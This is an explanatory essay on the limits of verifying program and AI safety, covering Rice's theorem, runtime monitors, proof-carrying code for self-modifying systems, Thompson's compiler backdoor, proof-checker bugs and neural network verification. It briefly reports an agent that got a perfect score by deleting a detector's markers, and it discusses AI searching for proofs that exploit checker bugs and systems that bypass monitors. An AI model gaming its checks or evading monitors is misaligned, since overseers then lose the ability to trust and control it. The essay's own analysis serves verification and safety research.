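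Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses "opening the safe" to stand for anything a program must never do. For any computation C, we can write a program that runs C and then opens the safe. The program opens the safe only if C ends, so it is safe exactly when C runs forever. A checker that could recognise every safe program could therefore also solve the halting problem. Pérez-Acle credits this construction to Alfonseca and colleagues.

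Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to almost everything people might want to know about a program's behaviour. No algorithm can decide a property of what programs compute if some programs have it and others don't. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the usual proof. Suppose that a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks the property, and that some program q has it. For any computation C, we can write a program that runs C and then behaves like q. This program has the property if C ends and lacks it if C doesn't, so a test for the property would reveal whether C ends. If the do-nothing program has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

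The theorem is about what a program does, not what its text contains. A checker can easily determine whether a program contains an instruction to open the safe. If it contains none and can't add one later, it will never open the safe.

### What watching can confirm

Rice's theorem applies equally to all properties of behaviour, but some rules are harder to check than others. Pérez-Acle compares three rules: that a program must never open the safe, that it must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives, and that it must eventually answer every request.

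| Rule | Can a checker confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Never let the secret affect the report | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, within a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |

Seeing a program open the safe proves a violation, but a thousand steps without incident don't rule out that it will open the safe on the next one.

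Leaks are harder to confirm. Consider a program that publishes "0" immediately if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1, first runs some computation C and publishes "0" only if C ends. This program leaks the secret only if C never ends, and while C is running, nobody can tell whether the report is slow or will never appear. A procedure that confirmed every leak would therefore confirm that C never ends whenever that is true. Compliance is no easier to confirm, because a program that runs C and then publishes the secret complies only if C never ends.

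The rule about answering requests fails in a similar way. On request number n, a program could run C for n steps, loop forever if C has ended by then, and answer otherwise. It answers every request only if C never ends, and it could stop answering after any number of prompt answers. No procedure can confirm every violation either, because a program that runs C to the end before answering might just be slow.

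Pérez-Acle proves that a rule about visible behaviour can be confirmed only if a finite record of events can settle it permanently. Such a record can confirm "calls the audit program before writing anything" but not "never leaks anything". The article recommends confirmable rules to people who need a guarantee they can check. This advice is useful as long as the recorded event is related to the harm people want to prevent, since a program could call the audit program and then leak data anyway.

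### A program as hard as Goldbach's conjecture

In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Explaining Science (2019), a blog post updated in November 2026, still describes the conjecture as unproved. Pérez-Acle uses it to write a short, simple program that tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds an even number that isn't the sum of two primes.

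This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. In a test, it checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without opening the safe, and mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. As with the Collatz program, these results prove nothing about larger numbers. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, opened the safe at step 1,001, so it would have passed a 1,000-step test.

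But no theorem rules out a proof that the Goldbach program is safe. Somebody may prove the conjecture next week, and that would prove the program safe too. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker statement and that the proof had passed checking in Lean. The statement is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. All primes qualify, but so do some other numbers, such as 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2. In August, nobody knew whether a program that opens the safe only if it finds an exception to this weaker statement would ever open it. It is now known that it never will. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, have solved dozens of open problems in the last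 few months.

A checker that never accepts an unsafe program will always miss some safe ones. If the checker accepts a program only when it finds valid evidence that the program is safe, we can write a program q that searches for evidence the checker would accept that q itself is safe, and does something harmful if it finds any. The checker can't accept q, because q would then find that evidence and do harm. So q searches forever and does no harm, which makes it a safe program that the checker misses. Anyone who trusts the checker can follow this argument and add q to the list of accepted programs by hand, but the same method then produces another safe program that the longer list misses. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers, and each version was less than a thousand characters longer than its checker.

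### What a time limit buys

A checker can always decide whether a program opens the safe within, say, a million steps by running it for that long somewhere harmless. Many systems limit computation for similar reasons. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum, for example, limits how much computation each transaction can use.

Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right must take about as long on some programs as running them would take. A program can run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers well before the time limit, the program still has time to make the answer wrong.

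Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, and wrote a program against each. Only the checker that ran programs for the whole period was right every time. One that ran them for half the period was wrong at every limit. When the limit was 1,024 steps, the program written against it opened the safe at step 515.

Real computers have finite memory, so a program that receives no new input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. Every question about its behaviour is therefore decidable in principle. But a machine with only 100 bits of memory has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, and at a billion steps per second it could take about 40 trillion years to go through them all.

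### How often are programs this hard?

All these proofs use programs that somebody designed to defeat a checker. To see how ordinary programs behave, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million at random, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Of these, 1.6% ever opened the safe, most of them within a few steps. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

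The confidentiality test made one kind of mistake no matter how long it ran. It wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that kept the secret, depending on program length. The wrongly rejected programs published the same endless report for both secrets but at different speeds, so one copy was longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

The simulations suggest that hard cases are rare unless somebody looks for them. This is plausible, but random strings of instructions aren't much like the programs that people or language models write. The error rates also leave out programs whose true status Pérez-Acle's methods couldn't determine, and these may include the hardest ones. Self-rewriting agents complicate this further because their edits aren't random. A system that keeps whatever passes a test is in effect searching for ways to pass it. For example, a Darwin Gödel Machine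 agent got a perfect score by deleting the detector's markers.

### Preventing what nobody can predict

People can stop a program from breaking a rule without knowing whether it would have broken it. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares three ways of enforcing a rule on programs from untrusted sources. Static analysis accepts or rejects a program before it runs. A monitor watches the program as it runs and steps in just before a violation. A rewriter changes the program before it runs so that it can't break the rule, but must leave the behaviour of any program that already obeys the rule essentially unchanged.

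| Rule | Static analysis | Monitor | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never write to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| Behave as if a secret file didn't exist | No | No | Yes |
| Stop on at least one possible input | No | No | No |

The boot sector is the part of a disk from which a computer starts up. No static analysis can determine, for every program, whether the program will ever write there, but a monitor only has to block the write when the program attempts it.

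The secret file is in a folder whose contents the program is allowed to list. A monitor would have to decide whether the program behaves as it would if the file weren't there, which is undecidable. A rewriter doesn't have to decide this, because it can change the program so that the listing omits the file. This change stops the program from reacting to the file, and has no effect if the program would have ignored it anyway.

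A monitor must also be able to act in time. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. To verify this signal, a monitor would have to determine whether the program will ever use the resource again. If the monitor waits to see, two programs may already be using the resource at once by the time it can act.

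Monitors are especially useful for self-modifying systems. A monitor that guards the boot sector doesn't depend on how the program works, so it also protects against every later version of the program, provided the system can't alter or bypass the monitor.

### Will the next version still be safe?

Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to self-modification, which he models as a rule that takes any program and returns its successor. A change preserves a property if the program and its successor either both have it or both lack it. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change preserves the property. One condition is that programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike. Whether the property is preserved then depends only on what the program computes, and Rice's theorem applies.

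He then concludes that even if people know a program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be. This doesn't follow from his theorem, as his own example shows. In that example, the property is answering every input, and the successor never answers any input except 0, so it never has the property. Anyone who knows that the present version has the property therefore knows that the successor won't. The undecidable part was whether the present version had the property, and his conclusion assumes that this is known.

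The conclusion is still true, for a simpler reason. Suppose a program only replaces itself with a second program, which runs C and then opens the safe. The original is harmless, but its replacement is safe exactly when C never ends, so no algorithm can decide for every program of this kind whether it will still be safe after the change.

A program can keep changing its behaviour forever and still have a lasting guarantee. Suppose version 1 prints 1 and replaces itself with version 2, which prints 2 and replaces itself with version 3, and so on. A short proof shows that no version ever opens the safe. Gumbau Mezquita's claim is therefore too strong when he argues that a guarantee can last only once a system has stopped changing what it does, which would make the system "narrow" instead of general. The program in this example is not a general intelligence, but it shows that the argument has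 to rest on the system being free to make any change at all.

### Machines built to stop

Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can check an arbitrary AI system and conclude that developers should build systems that are easier to check. A single pass through a neural network of fixed size takes a fixed number of steps, so it always ends. If the network's input has L bits, a checker could in principle try all 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs.

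Since that is usually impractical, they suggest a filter much like SEVerA's contracts, in which a fixed program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with an approved default. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is writing a program that checks outputs correctly.

The halting problem arises again when a system runs in a loop. A language model writes one token after another until it produces a marker that ends the text, and it might never produce one, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of tokens. An agent runs the model inside another loop, and that loop needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues propose either a counter for the whole system or a mechanism inside the model that forces it into a final state after a manageable number of steps.

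They also state that if a system is guaranteed to stop, its other properties are decidable, but this requires a limit on the inputs as well. For example, a program that takes any whole number n above 1 and checks whether 2n is the sum of two primes always stops, but determining whether it ever outputs "no" would settle Goldbach's conjecture.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that limiting the problem to finite machines only moves the difficulty. He agrees that exhaustive search can, in principle, verify one fixed, finite system, but says the search may take far too long to carry out. This is a fair objection to exhaustive search, though not to the filter. He also argues that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might turn into. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure, let alone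 decide which ones do. But developers need a guarantee that broad only if they let the system turn into anything. Melo and colleagues want them to build systems only from parts and operations with proven properties, which leaves a smaller but still infinite set of possible systems.

### From "no general procedure" to "cannot be verified"

Some writers draw much broader conclusions from these theorems. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue from the work of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no AI system can be both fully general and certifiably safe as it changes.

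The theorems rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but they leave room for proofs about particular programs. Almost any programming language can express the Goldbach program, yet other programs in the same language may still be possible to analyze, and engineers have proved compilers and other useful software correct. An AI system might be too complicated for anyone to prove much about it, but that depends on the system and on the people and tools available, and the halting problem doesn't settle it.

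The theorems matter more when a system must handle whatever code it receives, as when an agent keeps writing new programs and a gatekeeper has to approve each one. Even then, the gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Pérez-Acle points out that it needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must accept and nothing it must refuse. The Linux kernel already works like this with small extension programs known as eBPF programs. It runs only those it can prove safe, and rejects some harmless ones.

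A self-modifying system can do the same with proof-carrying code. Each proof must show that the new version has the required property and will require the same kind of proof before the next change. If the first version has the property and the proof checker is sound, every later version has it too. This works as long as the rule and the checker stay the same, but Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about a replacement checker.

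Here the checker only has to check a proof it is given after each change, which always takes a finite time. Gumbau Mezquita's objection that such rechecking is "subject to no general guarantee of correctness" would be right if the checker had to determine, without a proof, whether an arbitrary program was safe.

His argument about supervision has a similar weakness. He argues that only another general AI could supervise a general AI, so every supervisor would need its own supervisor. A supervisor would have to be very capable if it had to predict everything the system might do. But Lean's kernel, a small program, checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no person could explain from end to end.

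His argument about testing is stronger. For any finite set of test inputs, some program behaves perfectly on all of them and badly on every other input, and a system could in theory move from one such program to another as its testers add new tests. He extends this to every checker that finishes in finite time, arguing that it can examine only a limited part of a program's behaviour. But a checker can also read the code, and if the code has no way of opening the safe, reading it can show that the program won't open the safe on any of infinitely many inputs.

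Gumbau Mezquita notes that when proofs are required, the system must wait while the checker works and must give up safe actions whose proofs are too long. Pérez-Acle's experiments give a rough idea of how many safe programs a crude rule can reject. The rule accepted only machines in which the forbidden action appears nowhere. Among all possible machines of a very simple type, it accepted 71.9% of the safe ones with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Better proof methods would accept more, but never all safe programs in a full programming language.

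## What a completed proof covers

A safety proof is about a mathematical description of a program, so the real program can be unsafe even if the proof is valid. The proof applies to the real program only if the specification matches what people meant, the description of the machine matches the actual machine, and the inputs stay within the range the proof covers. The software that checked the proof and compiled the program must also work correctly.

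### A true theorem about the wrong thing

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, includes a failed attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The Lean version allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

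Nobody can prove a false statement, so this mistake would probably come to light. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. It requires only that the sum of two primes minus the target equal 0. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one also gives 0. For the target 20, the primes 3 and 3 pass because 6 − 20 counts as 0. Six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the statement is true even though it isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

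Someone who knows Lean can find such a mistake in a statement of a few lines, but some statements are much longer. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on over 10,000 lines of code that Lean's main library doesn't yet contain. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

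### 123 libraries and one kernel

Proofs about software used to be too expensive for most projects. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the seL4 proof has 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs and prepared fixes for them. One bug could make libexpat, a library for reading XML files, write past the end of its memory.

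The proofs cover short test programs that developers had already written to look for crashes in the libraries. Each program passes a string of bytes to some of a library's functions, so developers can try huge numbers of random inputs. For one such program, Claude's proof shows that the compiled code exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could never establish this, because there are more than 2<sup>500,000,000</sup> possible inputs of that size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantee applies to a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor.

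The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, library functions that the test program never calls, or the same library compiled for the different type of processor in most PCs. It also doesn't rule out that a library could misread every file without crashing. The seL4 proof establishes much more, that the kernel does what its specification requires, so its 20 person-years aren't directly comparable with what the new proofs took. But few of these 123 libraries would ever have received that much work.

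A fault can also be in something the proof assumes. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a program for compressing data, with random inputs. The inputs exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software the verified program needs to run.

### A compiler that hides its own changes

Even a perfect proof about source code may not protect the user if the compiler produces machine code that does something else. Ken Thompson described an extreme case in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

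An attacker first alters a compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see this, so the attacker makes a second alteration, which causes the compiler to insert both alterations whenever it compiles its own source code. The attacker compiles this version once, then deletes both alterations from the source. Inspecting the source code can no longer reveal the attack, but every compiler that people build from it with the altered one will still contain both alterations.

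David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler with a separate origin. Suppose S is the clean source code and A is the suspect compiler.

1. Compile S with the second compiler to get a new compiler, X. X and A contain different machine code, because the two compilers translate differently. But X should behave as S specifies.
2. Compile S with X to get Y.
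3. Compare Y with A. If A is a faithful translation of S that also compiled itself, the two should be identical, byte for byte. If A contains Thompson's alterations, they will differ.

This works only if a compiler always gives the same output for the same source code. The second compiler may have faults, as long as they don't affect how it compiles S. A match shows that A corresponds to S, but somebody still has to check S itself.

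Proof checkers need a similar precaution. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel accepted because of a bug. A week-old version of Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it because of a different bug. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, argues that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed both bugs. This is reasonable, but two checkers give less protection when an AI is searching for a proof that both will accept. If each checker independently accepts one bad proof in a thousand, both will accept about one in a million, but that estimate doesn't apply to a search that targets weaknesses in both.

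Lean now comes with a checker called con-leche that has been proved correct. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that the compiler could still introduce errors, so a colleague used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler that is unlikely to introduce the same errors. Lean's original kernel checked the correctness proof, which also assumes that set theory is consistent. People still have to trust something, but a false theorem now has to get past several quite different checks.

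### Proving things about every input to a neural network

A specification for a neural network usually gives a range of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for all of them. The simplest way to prove that the network meets the specification is to work out the smallest and largest values each unit can have.

Many networks use a step called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(a − b), where a is between 0.9 and 1.1 and b is between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest possible difference is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the largest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. The difference is therefore always positive, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. These two subtractions are enough to prove that the output is between 0.3 and 0.7 for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

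This method can also produce ranges that are far too wide. If x is between 0 and 1, each term in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) has the range [0, 1]. The difference is always 0, but the method treats the terms as if they could vary separately, so it gives the range [−1, 1]. A verifier using this range could not prove that the result is below 0.5. In a deep network, such overestimates can grow from layer to layer.

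Better methods track how each value depends on x. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is simply x, so the difference is x − x = 0. If x can be anywhere from −1 to 1, ReLU bends at 0, so no single straight line matches it. The verifier can instead bound it between two lines, such as 0.5x below and 0.5x + 0.5 above, which limits the difference to between −0.5 and 0.5. To get the exact answer, the verifier can split the range at 0. ReLU(x) is 0 on the left and x on the right, so the difference is 0 in both halves.

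However, splitting takes a lot of computation. If 300 units could each be on either side of their bend, there are up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, a number with 91 digits. Verifiers are therefore designed to prove as much as possible with straight lines and split only where it helps most.

### How large a network can be

Developers of these tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams submitted tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

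Some of the networks are small. Each ACAS Xu network, which advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights, less than three times as many as Pomerleau's ALVINN. Its five inputs are the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds. One standard requirement is that the network must not advise that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is nearly straight ahead, within a certain range of distances, and approaching. Because each input is a physical quantity, people can state this requirement exactly.

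VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, is at the other end. The typical requirement for a network like this is local robustness, which means that changing a given picture by less than a certain amount never alters its label. The number of weights is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a verifier may succeed on a large network if only a few pixels can change and run out of time on a smaller one if they all can. Although VGG-16 is among the problems, the tools can't necessarily prove everything people want to know about it. A proof of local robustness also doesn't show that the original label was right, and it covers only pictures close to the ones somebody chose.

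Rounding creates another gap. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost. A network could therefore lack a property that its exact version has. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules for 2026 because, under the earlier tolerance for rounding, two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The new rules treat borderline cases consistently, but they don't remove the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic.

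### What to specify when there is no right answer

Pilots can agree that "no conflict" is bad advice when another plane is approaching. Clustering has no such agreed answers, but we can still set some requirements. For example, the order of the data shouldn't affect the result, and every point should be in the group with the nearest centre. A program can check both requirements, but meeting them doesn't guarantee a useful clustering. In the earlier example of a rectangle's four corners, splitting by height and splitting by width both pass. A clustering that groups patients by their hospital's scanner could also pass.

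People can prove that small changes to an anomaly detector's input have small effects on its score. Suppose the score is the distance from a new picture to the nearest stored picture of a good product, and the alarm goes off above 6. Moving a picture by some distance can't change its score by more than that distance. If a picture scores 5 and 100 of its pixels change by 0.05 each, the picture moves √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5, so its new score is at most 5.5 and the change can't set off a false alarm. But if the change is a faint scratch, the same proof shows that the detector will miss it. Whether the guarantee is desirable depends on what counts as a defect, which the specification doesn't define.

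Specifications can also compare two networks. The language that the competition adopted in 2026 allows this, so a developer could require an updated detector's score to stay within 0.1 of the old detector's score on a given range of pictures. This requirement needs no labels and would be useful for systems that keep changing. But it would also preserve the old detector's mistakes and rule out any improvement that changes a score by more than 0.1.

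### Certain but unread

Reading all 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take more than a year at one line every two seconds without a break. Nanoda checked the full proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The log also shows that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an assumption.

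The statement, however, is short enough for people to check. It is about the zeta function ζ, which equals 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + … for some values of s and which mathematicians can extend to others in only one way. The hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s isn't one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) presented a formal version well over a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have written the statement to fit the proof.

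Readable proofs don't have this security. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that a 940-page proof written by a person appeared online the same day as Alpöge's. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in the 940-page proof.

Mathematicians still want an explanation alongside a checked proof, and the check doesn't guarantee that the explanation is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written proof. An AI translating an argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. This doesn't make the Lean theorem any less true, but the written proof may not describe the reasoning that Lean checked. A language model's written reasoning can similarly differ from the computation that produced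 its answer.

Few decisions outside mathematics have a specification as good as the Riemann hypothesis. A bank wants a system that lends to people who will repay, but whether they repay depends on events that haven't happened yet. The bank could specify instead that two applicants who differ only in their recorded sex must get the same decision. This is exact, and a verifier might prove that a small network satisfies it. But the network could still treat women worse by relying on part-time work or a career break. To rule that out, somebody would have to decide which differences in outcome are unfair, and people disagree about this even when they have all the facts.

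### Should AI safety rest on proofs?

Some researchers want to base AI safety on proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that shows an AI system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) suggests that AI could extract what a neural network has learned and turn it into ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about. This plan would need interpretation to succeed first.

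As with proof-carrying code, the main attraction of a proof is that people don't have to trust whatever wrote the program. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 produced code with a valid proof for 95.0% of 423 specifications.

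The effort required is also much less of an objection to formal proof than it was. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Critics reply that proofs were only part of the work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that AI-written proofs find real bugs, but argue that the hard part is now choosing the right specification and model. They work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if people continue to need experts. But the misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture and the error beneath the verified zlib both support their point. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*,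 recommends that developers state exactly what they have verified and what they are assuming.

A water tank illustrates both positions. The tank holds 100 litres, and a pump adds at most 2 litres between checks of the water level. An AI controls the pump, but a fixed rule switches the pump off whenever a check finds 95 litres or more. The pump therefore keeps running only if the last check found less than 95 litres, so the water never reaches 97. This proof holds whatever the AI does and however often it rewrites itself, provided it can't change the rule. But if a worker installs a pump that adds 6 litres between checks, the level can go from 94.5 to 100.5 and the tank overflows, even though the proof is still valid for the old pump.

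Its defenders can answer that engineers have always had to check such assumptions, and that a written proof at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for using proofs where people can measure the danger, such as a water level, or define it exactly, such as access to a file.

Proofs are less suited to much of what an AI agent does. If an agent answers patients' questions about medicines, its developers could require it never to recommend more than the maximum dose of any drug on a list, and a program could check each answer for this. But the check could miss an answer that frightens a patient into stopping treatment, because such an answer may not mention a dose.
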